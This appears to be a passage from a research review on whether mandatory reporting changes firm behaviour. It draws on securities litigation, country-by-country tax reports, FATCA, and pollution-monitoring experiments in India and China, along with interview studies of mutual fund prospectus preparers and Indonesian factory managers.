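In July 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that had ruled against Union Oil, decided a suit against the computer maker Silicon Graphics. It held that investors must start a case with detailed facts strongly suggesting that executives were at least deliberately reckless. Investors usually have to do this before they can demand any internal documents, so the ruling made many suits much harder to bring. Companies based outside the western states did not face the same change, so they provide a comparison group.

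Hopkins (2018), in *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?*, used this comparison and found that misreporting increased among companies in the Ninth Circuit, as expected if the threat of lawsuits deters misreporting. But the Ninth Circuit includes Silicon Valley, and the ruling came near the peak of the technology boom. Young internet companies were under intense pressure to report growth, and many ran out of money after share prices collapsed in 2000. Even a careful comparison with technology companies in Texas or Massachusetts may not fully remove the effect of the boom. Enron's collapse and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed soon afterwards, leaving only a short period to observe the ruling's effect separately.

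The Supreme Court's decision in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, in June 2010, reduced the threat of American securities-fraud suits against foreign companies. It held that the main American law against securities fraud covers only shares bought on an American exchange or otherwise in the United States. A foreign company listed in both London and New York no longer had to fear an American suit from investors who had bought its shares in London. Within a month Congress moved to restore the government's powers over fraud abroad, so the decision's lasting effect was mainly on private lawsuits.

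Studies of *Morrison* disagree about whether those lawsuits had done any good. *What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (Licht and colleagues, 2018) looked at share prices when the justices first signalled how they would rule. If investors valued the right to sue as protection against fraud, shares in the affected foreign companies should have fallen, but they rose or barely moved. *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* (Naughton and colleagues, 2019) found that affected companies voluntarily disclosed less after the decision, which suggests that the fear of lawsuits had encouraged them to disclose more.

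Both findings could be true. When investors win a securities suit, the company usually pays, so its current shareholders bear much of the cost. The prospect of fewer settlements could therefore raise its share price, even if its managers also become less careful. Foreign companies still faced suits from investors who bought their shares in New York, so the decision only reduced the threat. Neither result measures fraud, and a company can tell investors less without behaving worse.

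## Natural experiments with confidential tax filings

Outsiders could obtain the filings in all of the natural experiments above, even if they had to buy scans from a vendor. Multinational companies with revenue above a threshold must file a tax report that only government agencies can read. Researchers can compare companies on either side of the threshold to find out whether filing a confidential report changes their conduct.

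### What multinationals tell the tax authorities

A multinational can reduce its tax bill by moving profit on paper, which economists call profit shifting. Suppose its German subsidiary makes machines, is taxed at 30% on its profits, and pays a large licence fee to a sister company on an island with no corporate tax. Much of the profit will then appear on the island, where the group may have no staff. The German tax office could see the subsidiary's accounts, but it usually knew little about the rest of the group.

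In 2015 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a standard country-by-country report to fill this gap. The European Union and many countries outside it have required the report since 2016. A multinational with annual revenue of at least €750 million must state its revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets in each country, and list its subsidiaries and what they do. *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger 2019) explains that the parent company files the report with its home tax authority, which shares it with the other participating countries where the group operates. All of these countries must keep it confidential.

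The threshold exempts 85% to 90% of multinationals, but the rest account for about 90% of corporate revenue. Tax authorities can use the reports to decide which companies to audit. A row showing €500 million of profit and no employees would stand out.

Hugger treats the report as an increase in the chance of detection. Suppose a company moves €1 of profit from a country that taxes it at 30% to one that taxes it at 10%. If nobody notices, the company saves 20 cents. If an auditor notices, the company pays the full 30 cents in tax plus a fine of, say, 20 cents. The move saves money on average if the chance of detection is below 50%, so a report that raises the chance from 40% to 60% should stop it.

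Sceptics doubted the reports would make much difference. Hugger cites the objection that most tax planning exploits legal gaps, so an auditor who spots it may be unable to act on it. Hugger also cites Henry, Massel and Towery, who compared three American tax disclosure requirements and found that only one reduced tax avoidance.

### Effective tax rates rose

A company's effective tax rate is its tax divided by its profit before tax. A company that shifts less profit to low-tax countries should have a higher effective tax rate.

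Hugger followed 11,083 companies from 98 countries between 2010 and 2018, using a difference-in-differences design. Companies in the comparison group had revenue between a quarter of the reporting threshold and the threshold itself. Effective tax rates at the reporting companies rose by 0.975 percentage points relative to this group, from an average of 28.6%. Hugger found no effect when repeating the test with a false start date, a false threshold, or financial companies, most of which the new rule hardly affected.

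Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, used difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity to study multinationals in the European Union, and reported that effective tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Corporate Transparency on Tax Avoidance*, used only regression discontinuity, on EU companies with revenue near €750 million, and estimated a rise of 5 to 6 points. They note that Joshi's own discontinuity estimate was about the same size as theirs but much less precise.

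| Study | Companies | Design | Rise in effective tax rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugger | 98 countries, wide range of sizes | Difference-in-differences | About 1 point |
| Joshi | EU multinationals | Both | 1 to 2 points |
| Tuinsma and colleagues | EU multinationals near the threshold | Regression discontinuity | 5 to 6 points |

The larger estimate applies only to companies near the threshold. Tuinsma and colleagues think tax authorities already knew how the very largest multinationals avoided tax, in which case a new report would have changed little for those companies. That makes it risky to apply the 6 points to every company. Tuinsma and colleagues do so in a rough calculation and get €26 billion a year in extra tax, but they warn against reading too much into the exact estimate.

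### Staying below €750 million

Some companies seem to have avoided the report by keeping their revenue down. Hugger found that by 2018 the concentration of companies just below the threshold had grown by more than 20%. To stay below it, a company can postpone an investment, book a one-off sale in the following year, misstate its revenue or split in two. Some splits may have had nothing to do with tax reporting. Hugger gives the example of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics maker whose revenue fell from more than twice the threshold to about 93% of it after selling a large part of its business to Google in 2017.

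Hugger's later paper, *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024), found that privately owned companies and those that avoided more tax were especially likely to keep their revenue just below the reporting threshold. Neither Joshi nor Tuinsma and colleagues found such clustering among European companies. Hugger suspects that Joshi's test covered too wide a range of revenues to detect it.

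The disagreement matters because clustering can produce a false effect in a regression discontinuity study. In an invented example, 100 companies are just above the threshold and 100 are just below it, and both groups have an average effective tax rate of 25%. If 20 companies with a rate of 10% move from above the threshold to below it, the average above rises to 28.75% and the average below falls to 22.5%. A researcher would find a gap of more than 6 points, even though no company had changed how much tax it paid. If Hugger is right about the clustering, some of the 5 to 6 points probably comes from companies moving below the threshold.

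Companies also avoid thresholds for public reports. Hugger cites studies of Japan and Australia, which published tax information about companies with incomes above a certain level. In both countries, unusually many companies reported incomes just below that level. Companies that avoid confidential reports cannot be avoiding immediate publicity, so they must have some other reason. They may fear a tax audit, but they may also want to avoid the work of compiling the figures or the risk of a leak.

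### A higher rate without more tax

An effective tax rate can rise because a company pays more tax or because it makes less profit. Hugger calculated that a one-percentage-point rise should have brought OECD countries about €28 billion a year if nothing else had changed. But the reporting companies' tax payments did not rise relative to the comparison group's. Their revenue and profits grew more slowly, and they invested less. Hugger suggests that they responded to the rule partly by reducing activity, and that some used past losses to lower their tax bills. Large companies may also have had a few poor years for unrelated reasons.

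Subsidiaries' accounts offer a better test of profit shifting. Before the rule, a subsidiary's return on its assets was about 0.1 points lower for every extra point of local tax, as profit shifting would produce. In the reporting groups, this link weakened by more than 40%. Subsidiaries in high-tax countries also kept a larger share of their group's profits, but this result was no longer statistically significant when Hugger excluded subsidiaries in the group's home country.

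The change took time. Hugger estimated that effective tax rates rose by about 0.7 percentage points in 2016 and 0.6 in 2017, neither statistically significant, and by 1.7 points in 2018. Joshi likewise found that profit shifting started to decline only in 2018 and called the effect limited so far. Companies may have needed time to reorganise or waited to see what the authorities would do.

Some companies kept their profits in low-tax countries and defended them by adding assets and spending more on labour there. *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (De Simone and Olbert, 2021) examines subsidiaries in six European countries with favourable tax rules (Switzerland, Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands). After 2016, subsidiaries of reporting companies increased their tangible assets there by about 2% of total assets relative to subsidiaries of smaller groups,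 or roughly €14 million to €16 million each. Their spending on labour rose by about 5%. The increases were smaller in other European countries, and the groups' total investment did not detectably change. The reporting companies also closed subsidiaries in tax havens.

De Simone and Olbert interpret the new investment as an attempt to justify existing tax avoidance, since a profit of €500 million in Ireland looks less suspicious if the company employs 300 people there. The investment is a change in conduct, and it serves one of the OECD's aims, to bring taxable profits and real activity together. But the OECD probably hoped companies would move their profits to where their workers were. Moving the workers instead may leave other governments with fewer jobs and no additional tax revenue.

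### The most aggressive companies

Tuinsma and colleagues divided companies by how aggressively they had avoided tax. Almost all the effect came from companies with low effective tax rates but no subsidiaries in tax havens. The heaviest avoiders, which had both low rates and haven subsidiaries, responded much less, apparently because the savings still outweighed the added risk. Companies with high rates did not respond.

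Hugger appears to have found the opposite, that more aggressive companies raised their rates more. But Hugger measured aggressiveness mainly by the effective tax rate before the rule, so companies with low rates and no haven subsidiaries counted as aggressive. The two results are compatible if low-tax companies generally responded but those using havens responded less. Companies with unusually low rates one year also tend to have higher rates later, which may exaggerate Hugger's result. The split by Tuinsma and colleagues relies on a commercial database that, according to Hugger, has only patchy data on haven subsidiaries.

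### When outsiders can read the tax reports too

European banks have had to publish country-by-country reports since 2014. Overesch and Wolff, cited by Hugger, found that affected banks' effective tax rates rose by 2.5 percentage points, mainly at banks with haven subsidiaries. Joshi's dissertation, *Global Tax Transparency and Tax Behaviour*, found less profit shifting by the banks' industrial affiliates. These effects look larger than the usual estimates for confidential reporting. But the banks' reports gave new information to tax authorities as well as to the public, so researchers cannot tell how much of the effect came from publicity.

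A newer EU law requires about 6,000 multinationals to publish country-by-country tax figures, most of them for the first time by the end of 2026. It allows a cleaner comparison because tax authorities have received similar figures confidentially since 2016, so publication should add pressure only from outside readers. *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (Soffe and Incerti, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, examines whether listed European companies changed their behaviour between the law's announcement in 2021 and the first publications.

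Effective tax rates rose by an estimated 1 to 2 points on average, and most of these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But rates rose sharply in energy and utilities and in real estate, two industries that had attracted a lot of critical press coverage. Soffe and Incerti summarize this rise as 5 to 8 points, although their main estimates are about 9 points for energy and utilities and 7 for real estate.

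Most of the increase came from companies rated on their environmental and social record, which Soffe and Incerti treat as a sign that a company cares about its reputation. Among European energy companies, tax rates rose by 9.7 percentage points at those with a rating and 3.5 at those without. In real estate, the increases were 10.5 and 3.3. They suggest that the rated companies started paying more tax before their first figures became public so that those figures would look better.

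The energy result is hard to trust because Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy companies' profits in 2022, and several European governments imposed windfall taxes on them. The global minimum tax that countries agreed on in 2021 also uses the €750 million threshold. That tax should not matter more to companies with a reputation to protect, so the larger effect among those companies is some evidence that publicity played a part. The real-estate result has fewer obvious rival explanations, but it comes from few companies.

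Banks are exempt from the new law because they already publish a more limited report. After 2021, effective tax rates at banks above €750 million in revenue fell by about 7 to 9 percentage points relative to smaller banks. Campaign groups had by then turned to other industries, and the address of a Transparency International website that tracked large banks' taxes now leads to a gaming site. Since the banks' filing duties had not changed, the fall looks like another case of firms behaving worse when outsiders stop reading about them, as happened after newspapers closed. However, interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, which may have affected large and small banks differently.

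The campaign for publication also makes the studies of confidential reporting harder to interpret. In 2016, the year companies had to start preparing the reports, the European Commission proposed making them public. Some companies may have cut their tax avoidance because they expected outsiders to see the figures eventually. De Simone and Olbert tested whether their results came from the companies with the most reputation to lose and concluded that they did not.

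### Foreign bank accounts

The United States taxes its citizens on their worldwide income, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to have trouble finding accounts abroad. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA) requires foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts to the IRS each year, either directly or through their own governments. If a bank refuses, American firms must withhold 30% of certain payments to it. Account holders with enough money abroad must also file a form, which the IRS can compare with the bank's report.

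Researchers cannot observe hidden accounts directly, so they look for evidence of one common use. *Taking the Long Way Home*, by Hanlon, Maydew and Thornock, describes Americans who hide money in a tax-haven company and then buy American shares and bonds through it. Official statistics record these purchases as foreign investment, so if evasion falls, investment from havens into the United States should fall too.

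De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, found that investment from tax havens in American shares was $7.8 billion to $15.3 billion lower on average after FATCA, and that investment from havens to the whole world fell by $56.6 billion to $78 billion. The higher American figure is a fall of 21% between 2012 and 2015, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. But American prosecutors were also pursuing Swiss banks during these years, which gave tax evaders another reason to worry.

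The IRS had hardly any FATCA data from banks during most of that period. It began accepting their reports only in January 2015, according to *Despite Spending Nearly $380 Million* (2018), a critical review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. TIGTA found that by September 2017 the IRS had received about 8.8 million new account records. More than 4.3 million had no taxpayer number or an invalid one, such as nine zeros, so the IRS could not easily match them to a person. The IRS had taken no compliance action on the records apart from sending banks error notices. TIGTA concluded that the law had "no ongoing compliance impact".

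That conclusion is compatible with the fall in haven investment, because TIGTA was assessing what the IRS did with the data. A review of enforcement would not identify people who moved their money before the first report arrived.

Eight years later the IRS was using the data, but not much. It identified 405 taxpayers who appeared to have large foreign accounts and had not filed their own form for 2019 to 2021, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance … Nonfilers* (2026). This is what the IRS did next:

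| Action | Taxpayers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referred for possible examination | 164 | 12 examined; 5 charged $39.7 million in tax and $80,000 in penalties |
| Sent a letter | 241 | 34 amended their returns, adding about $1.4 million in tax |

The IRS could have fined each of the other 393 taxpayers $10,000 for not filing, without examining them, but it chose not to. Officials told TIGTA that other parts of the IRS used the data and that the programme deterred evasion, but they had no figures to support either claim. By then the IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA.

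TIGTA's total of nearly $6.2 trillion for the 405 taxpayers' accounts presumably includes errors, because almost $6 trillion of it comes from three taxpayers. That averages nearly $2 trillion each, more than anyone has in the bank. Most of the 12 examinations ended without any change to the taxpayer's bill, so some of the people the IRS left alone may have owed nothing.

FATCA is weaker evidence about firms that report on themselves. Under FATCA, a bank reports on its customers and has little reason to hide an account, since it could lose 30% of its American payments. A tax evader therefore cannot skew the reported figure, as a plant manager can by choosing a convenient estimation method. The people who changed their conduct also faced personal punishment, whereas a company's executives can often leave the penalty to later shareholders.

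Some of the money may have gone into assets that the law did not cover. De Simone, Lester and Markle found that investment in homes and art rose after FATCA, and that more Americans gave up their citizenship. The 21% fall also covers only the years up to 2015, so it cannot show whether people became bolder once they learned how little the IRS was doing.

### Expected use or filing alone?

Companies that compiled the same country-by-country report responded differently depending on who would receive it. When a company's home country has adopted the rule, its report goes to tax authorities in all the participating countries where it operates. Otherwise, the company files only with authorities that demand a copy, and they do not pass it on. Hugger estimated that effective tax rates rose by 1.8 percentage points in the first group and 0.2 in the second. If compiling the report were enough to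 change conduct, for example by giving headquarters better information, both groups should have responded. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups come from different countries, but it favours the economic models' prediction that companies respond to how they expect authorities to use the reports.

Evidence from American companies supports the same conclusion. They already had to give the IRS a great deal of information about their foreign subsidiaries, so the IRS learned less from the new report. Their effective tax rates barely changed, while those of other companies rose by 1.3 percentage points. However, American companies may also have learned less from compiling the report, so this result separates the two explanations less clearly.

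Confidential filings can therefore change conduct even when no outsiders read them, and FATCA suggests that they can do so before the agency has read anything. De Simone and Olbert note that companies may respond even when a report contains nothing new to the authorities, as long as they believe it will lead to more enforcement. Companies have good reason to expect that from a tax authority, which employs auditors, can demand back taxes and penalties, and has an obvious use for profit figures. The coating plant's manager would have much less reason to expect it from an environmental agency that has stored ten years of forms without asking a question.

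## Field experiments on reporting pollution

Natural experiments leave doubt about whether the compared firms would otherwise have changed in the same way, and random assignment removes most of that doubt. Researchers have randomised how factories report pollution in one Indian city and how citizens complain about it across China. In both places the reports were readings from smokestack or wastewater monitors, and a person or a machine looked at them, so neither study tests the effect of reports that go unread.

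### Smokestack monitors in Surat

Surat is a textile city in the Indian state of Gujarat, with hundreds of fairly small factories that mostly burn coal or lignite. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board limits the particles in their smoke to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. To check, engineers visit a factory and take a sample from its chimney, and a laboratory dries and weighs the sample. Visits are infrequent, and factories can cut their emissions during them. *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan 2023) describes a plant whose emissions seem to have dropped only while the board was sampling them.

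A continuous monitor measures a factory's smoke all the time and sends the readings to the board. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, tested whether this makes factories pollute less. After a small pilot with some of their 373 plants, they randomly assigned the rest to install monitors at different times, and compared 141 plants with an early date to 139 with a late one. By June 2019, 97% of the early plants still operating were connected to the board, and none of the late ones were.

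The board also agreed to a set of graded warnings. Each week its system picked out the five plants with the worst emissions, and a plant that stayed among them faced a stronger response:

| Weeks in a row among the five worst | What the board did | When this step began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Text message and email | March 2018 |
| 2 | Email and letter | May 2018 |
| 3 | Meeting with the plant | July 2018 |
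| 4 | Site visit and manual smoke sample | September 2018 |

A plant that failed the manual sample could receive a legal notice and might eventually have to close. But the board could not penalise anyone based on the monitor readings, because Indian regulations accept only samples taken in person.

The trial therefore tested data that a computer read and an agency acted on only mildly. The board sent more letters and warnings, according to EPIC India, a research institute linked to the University of Chicago. Sudarshan, who worked on the trial, admits that the board did not carry out the scheme perfectly.

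Greenstone and colleagues found no detectable difference in pollution between the early and late plants. In manual samples taken around the end of 2018, the early plants averaged about 20 milligrams per cubic metre less than the late ones. The overall average was 185, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The early plants were also slightly less likely to meet the legal limit. Trained observers who graded the darkness of the smoke from outside saw no difference, and the early plants did not spend significantly more on pollution control.

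The warnings did seem to improve the data. Sudarshan reports that monitors at 66 plants transmitted more reliably after the board introduced the warnings. The plants' smoke was not measurably cleaner, so the better reporting did not amount to discipline.

### Why the monitored plants looked no cleaner

The trial may have been too small to detect an effect. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall of about 20%, and the manual samples are compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 28% rise. The same team later wrote in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) that the monitors have "no direct effect on emissions". They relied on a second test, in the paper's online appendix (2024), that uses the board's routine samples from 197 plants. It also found a difference close to zero, but the range was from a fall of about 21% to a rise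 of about 13%. Both tests could have missed a real fall of 10%, so "no large effect" would be a safer conclusion.

The comparison plants may also have changed their behaviour. About 40% of them had installed monitors by the end of the trial, although these were not yet sending data to the board. If owning a monitor makes a manager more careful, some of that benefit would have appeared in both groups. But nearly all the early plants had monitors, so a large effect should still have produced a difference between the groups.

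The late plants also knew that their turn was coming, and EPIC India suggests that they acted early because they expected their emissions to become visible soon. This is plausible because the last group was due to start installing monitors in February 2019, in the middle of the final survey. Average pollution in the whole sample had fallen from 338 milligrams per cubic metre in 2014 to 185. Plants preparing to be monitored could explain this fall, but so could something unrelated to the monitors. Gujarat had an economic downturn during the project, and 42 plants closed.

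The simplest explanation is that the plants had little to fear. The sixth-worst polluter in a group of more than a hundred received no warning about its emissions, and the site visits had begun only about three months before the final survey. Greenstone and colleagues (2020) list the unchanged regulations, the trial's size and the monitors at comparison plants among their possible explanations, but the data cannot distinguish between them. If the late plants cleaned up in anticipation, reporting worked but the trial did not detect its effect.

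### The same monitors with fines attached

In 2019 the board started a market in permits to emit particles, and the researchers also randomised which plants joined it. All 318 plants in this second experiment had to install monitors. The board put 162 of them into the market and left 156 under the old rules. Both groups had to report, so they differed in what the board did with the readings.

Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram. The board set a limit on the group's total emissions, gave away 80% of the permits, and sold the rest. Plants could then trade permits. After each period of roughly a month, the board fined plants 200 rupees for each kilogram their permits didn't cover, taking the money from a deposit each plant had already paid.

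Permits sold for between 5 and 16 rupees per kilogram. A plant that was 100 kilograms short could buy permits for at most 1,600 rupees or risk a fine of 20,000. By Becker's condition, taking the risk makes sense only if the chance of a fine is below 8%, and with a working monitor a fine was close to certain. The old rules allowed much harsher punishments, including closure, but the board used them rarely and unpredictably.

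Missing data also cost plants money. If a monitor sent almost nothing for a week, the board assumed that the plant was emitting about 8 kilograms an hour, more than twice the average in manual samples taken before the market opened. An agency that receives no form from the coating plant could likewise assume a high figure and charge for it.

Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the comparison plants. They held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of them had met the old limit before the experiment. The two compliance rates measure different things, because a dirty plant can comply with the market's rules by buying permits. In the first period, two plants held too few permits, and one of them paid the fine. The other had not paid its deposit, and the board shut it for two weeks until it paid a deposit and a penalty of more than ten times what the permits would have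 cost.

Penalties were only part of the reason emissions fell. The board's first limit turned out to be stricter than the old rules, and the board then tightened it from 280 tonnes a month to 170. Trading also made each reduction cheaper. The market therefore shows the effect of the readings when an agency builds a full system of rules around them, and a fine added to the old system might have achieved less.

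The size of the fall is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers measured it with the plants' monitors, whose data had gaps, especially at comparison plants. If plants in the market polluted much more when their monitors were off, the true difference would be smaller. The difference remains statistically significant when the researchers fill the market plants' gaps with fairly high values, and disappears only with the extreme values that the board used as punishment. Market plants also had more reason than comparison plants to tamper with their monitors, since every kilogram they reported cost them money.

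Even so, the two Surat experiments together fit the economic models well. Readings had no measurable effect on pollution when they led to a letter, but probably reduced it by a fifth or more when they led to an automatic charge.

### Public and private complaints in China

In Surat the readings went to the board, but China has required local agencies since 2013 to post hourly readings from major polluters online. By 2020 this covered 24,620 firms responsible for more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions. Yet over a third of these firms broke a pollution limit in 2019. The agencies and anyone with an internet connection could see the violations, but often nothing happened.

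*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) includes accounts from local regulators, who said local politicians often told them unofficially not to hamper production. But social unrest over pollution could end a career, so the regulators also watched for signs of public anger.

Buntaine and colleagues randomly assigned all 24,620 firms to one of three groups and ran the experiment from May to December 2020. When a firm in the first group broke a limit, they did nothing. For the second group, a volunteer complained privately by contacting the local agency or telephoning the firm. For the third, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the agency. The private and public complaints were worded similarly. Before volunteers complained, graduate students checked each violation to weed out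 faulty readings. The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints.

| | Private complaints | Public complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in violations | 24% | 62% |
| Fall in sulphur dioxide concentration in smoke | Small, may be chance | 12.2% |
| Fall in chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution | Small, may be chance | 3.7% |

These are averages over every firm in each group, including the many that never broke a limit and so never received a complaint. The improvement came from firms that had broken limits in the weeks before the experiment. Most large polluters already owned the equipment to comply but sometimes switched it off to save energy, and running it again often cut their pollution well below the limit.

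The complaints gave the agencies no new information about the pollution, only evidence that somebody had noticed and was unhappy about it. Public complaints made this visible to other people too. To test whether visibility mattered, Buntaine and colleagues paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, which would otherwise have averaged fewer than one. Agencies replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts. For promoted posts, they were about 40% more likely to reply and over 60% more likely to show that they had inspected or audited the firm. Firms whose first complaint was promoted were less likely to break a limit again.

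This is strong evidence that publicity made the regulators act, but it is less certain that regulators account for the whole 62%. Most public complaints received no reply, and the researchers could not compare inspections after public and private complaints. Some agencies may have quietly telephoned the firm, and some firms may have seen the post and worried about it. Concern about their image with customers is probably not the main reason, because makers of consumer goods were not consistently more responsive than other firms. Private calls to the firms worked about as well as private complaints to the agencies.

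An agency that pursues one complaint might neglect other polluters. Buntaine and colleagues checked for this by assigning 95% of firms to the complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. Firms outside the complaint groups did no worse where complaints were more common. Separate government monitors measured about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air in the cities with more complaints. That estimate is imprecise, but it gives some reassurance that firms had not simply tampered with their own monitors.

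### From monitor readings to written filings

A manager who fills in a form can choose a flattering estimation method or a vague phrase, and a monitor leaves less room for that. It still leaves some, because someone has to calibrate it against manual samples. In 2017 the Gujarat board found suspiciously low readings from monitors when the plants themselves had arranged the calibration, and independent checks showed that true emissions were much higher.

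An earlier experiment in Gujarat, which Sudarshan describes, tested something closer to a written filing. Factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the board. The reports showed widespread compliance, but about 35% of plants in Surat and Ahmedabad were over the limit. When the researchers stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, the reports became more accurate. A filing that a firm writes about itself, without an auditor, probably needs at least as much checking.

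The Chinese result is even harder to apply to unread filings, because the firm or the agency learns from a complaint that someone has read the data. The firms that received no complaints are a better comparison, since their readings were public too. They kept breaking limits more often than the others. But every firm in the experiment had a monitor, so the results cannot show whether publishing the readings had already made all of them somewhat cleaner.

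The volunteers' case was also easy to make because they could point to a number above a legal limit and ask an agency to enforce the limit, and the firm could often comply by turning on a machine. Suppose instead that the coating plant's form shows 40 tonnes of solvent vapour, which is legal. A campaign group could still publicise the figure, but the agency would have no violation to investigate. The manager would also have more reason to resist if the only way to reduce the figure was to rebuild the coating line.

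Even the private complaints in China depended on public data, because the researchers found the violations in readings on government websites and passed them to the volunteers. If the readings had been confidential, the volunteers would have had no violations to report, publicly or privately, unless someone at a firm or agency had leaked the readings.

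## Interviews inside firms: what preparing a filing changes

Most of the studies so far measured firms from outside, so they rarely show whether preparing a filing changed anything. Some researchers have interviewed the people who prepare filings.

### Twenty people who produce prospectuses

A mutual fund pools savers' money to buy shares, bonds and other investments. Each American fund must publish a prospectus describing its strategy, risks and fees, and update it every year. Two law professors interviewed 20 people in 2023 and 2024 about how funds prepare these documents for *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (Lytton and Tucker, 2026). They chose people with hands-on experience of the work, including funds' own lawyers, outside lawyers, compliance officers, independent trustees and former SEC staff. The interviewees had about 28 years of experience on average.

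The interviewees readily admitted that few ordinary investors read a prospectus, but Lytton and Tucker conclude that having to produce one protects investors because it changes how people inside the fund behave.

Funds usually have lawyers draft their filings. This gives the lawyers a reason to ask what the investment managers are doing and some authority to object, in a business the managers otherwise dominate. Suppose a prospectus says that the fund buys bonds from financially solid companies, and its manager starts buying riskier ones because they pay more interest. A lawyer would probably lose an argument about which bonds are the better investment, but can point to the prospectus and tell the manager, in one interviewee's words, "this is what we need to do".

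The yearly update also brings together investment managers, accountants, risk and marketing staff, compliance officers and the trustees who oversee the fund. The lawyers who lead the process try to act as "good inspectors" rather than police, so that colleagues trust them and tell them about problems earlier. Outside lawyers see many funds' documents, so they can tell a fund whether it is safely "in the antelope herd" or "about to get picked off by the lions". This comparison offers limited reassurance because a common practice can still be wrong, as the backdating of stock options showed.

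When a fund updates its prospectus, staff have to compare the text with what the fund now does and deal with any difference. Interviewees called the prospectus the fund's "blueprint" and "playbook". Lawyers then carry wording and methods from one fund to another through bar committees, trade associations and their own contacts, so funds' practices become more alike.

Lytton and Tucker expect the duty to keep helping investors only as long as SEC enforcement stays credible and shareholder lawsuits remain a threat. The lawyer who tells a manager to sell the risky bonds relies on that threat, because without it the manager could ask what would happen if the fund ignored its prospectus.

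Some lawyers think the account also fits ordinary listed companies. In *Disclosure: What's the Point?* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, Jenkins writes that almost nobody reads company filings except claimants' lawyers and a few people who do it for a living. But claimants' lawyers are the readers a company has most reason to fear. Jenkins also quotes the law professor Ann Lipton, who uses the study to oppose an SEC proposal for half-yearly company reports. Lipton argues that less frequent reporting would give investors less information and also loosen boards' and managers' obligations to oversee the company.

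### Does the fund follow the text?

Interviewees summed up the process as "Say what you do, and do what you say". If a fund's manager has bought risky bonds that its prospectus doesn't allow, the fund can follow that maxim by selling the bonds or by rewriting the prospectus. Either makes the document accurate, but only selling the bonds changes the fund's conduct.

Smelcer, Tucker and Xia, in *Copy, Paste, Disclosure*, analysed the text of American mutual funds' disclosures from 2011 to 2022. Major changes in wording tended to accompany real changes in a fund's portfolio, so the documents carry information. But this does not show whether funds adjusted their investments to fit the text or the reverse. Funds also kept reusing standard language despite SEC warnings, especially language from other funds in the same family, so some of what lawyers describe as sharing good practice may just be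 copying.

The interviewees also said that imagining an ordinary reader helps lawyers resist jargon, because "you need to be able to explain this to your Aunt Mildred". This claim looks weaker, because Tucker and Xia (2023), in *Promise & Peril of Plain English*, examined every summary prospectus filed between 2010 and 2020 and found them long, complex and hard to read. Prospectuses also tended to become harder to read when a fund's risk increased, which is when an ordinary reader would most need a clear one.

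Funds may also have a commercial reason to do what they say. *Broken promises, competition, and capital allocation in the mutual fund industry* (Abis and Lines, 2024) found that investors withdraw money when a fund's holdings diverge from those of funds with similar stated strategies, although they reward funds that outperform those peers. A manager might therefore stick to solid bonds for fear of losing clients, whatever the lawyer says. Lytton and Tucker list competition among the outside pressures on funds, but their interviews cannot separate its effect from the SEC's.

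A prospectus is also partly a promise, so a lawyer can hold an investment manager to the strategy it states. The coating plant's form reports that 40 tonnes of vapour escaped last year, which commits the plant to nothing. The plant's lawyer would have similar leverage only if the form also had to describe how the plant controls its vapour.

### Indonesian factories learn about themselves

Factory managers in Indonesia describe something close to discovering a fault, such as a worn seal, in their own plants. In 1995 the country's environmental agency began publishing colour ratings of factories' pollution, from gold for the best to black for the worst, in a programme called PROPER. *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2009) compared rated factories with a control group and estimated that two standard measures of water pollution fell by about 32%.

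To find out why public ratings lead plants to cut pollution, Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda surveyed rated plants for *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?* (2004). Most earlier research had credited pressure from neighbours and shareholders. The survey suggested that a key reason was that managers learned more about their plants' emissions and how to cut them, which Afsah and colleagues call an "environmental audit" effect. This effect worked together with outside pressure, and they warn that giving managers the same information without publishing it may not be enough to cut pollution significantly.

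For *Information Disclosure and Environmental Regulation*, Lee interviewed managers at 18 firms in 2009 and 2010, after the agency had expanded PROPER. Sixteen said that the programme had been a major reason for changing their production processes. One petrochemical company, which had to report 37 measurements, had fallen just short of full compliance because a long dry summer had concentrated the ammonia in waste from the staff canteen. It hired a contractor to remove the waste. It also spent more than $700,000 on equipment to recover gas it had been burning off, and earned the money back within a year.

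Few of these managers had felt outside pressure. They had seen no effect on share prices and no interest from customers, and most had never had a dispute with local people over pollution. But many expected investors and the public to care more in future. A power-plant manager told Lee that under other regulations "nobody else knows" whether a company complies, and that public ratings made it easier for her to get money from the directors.

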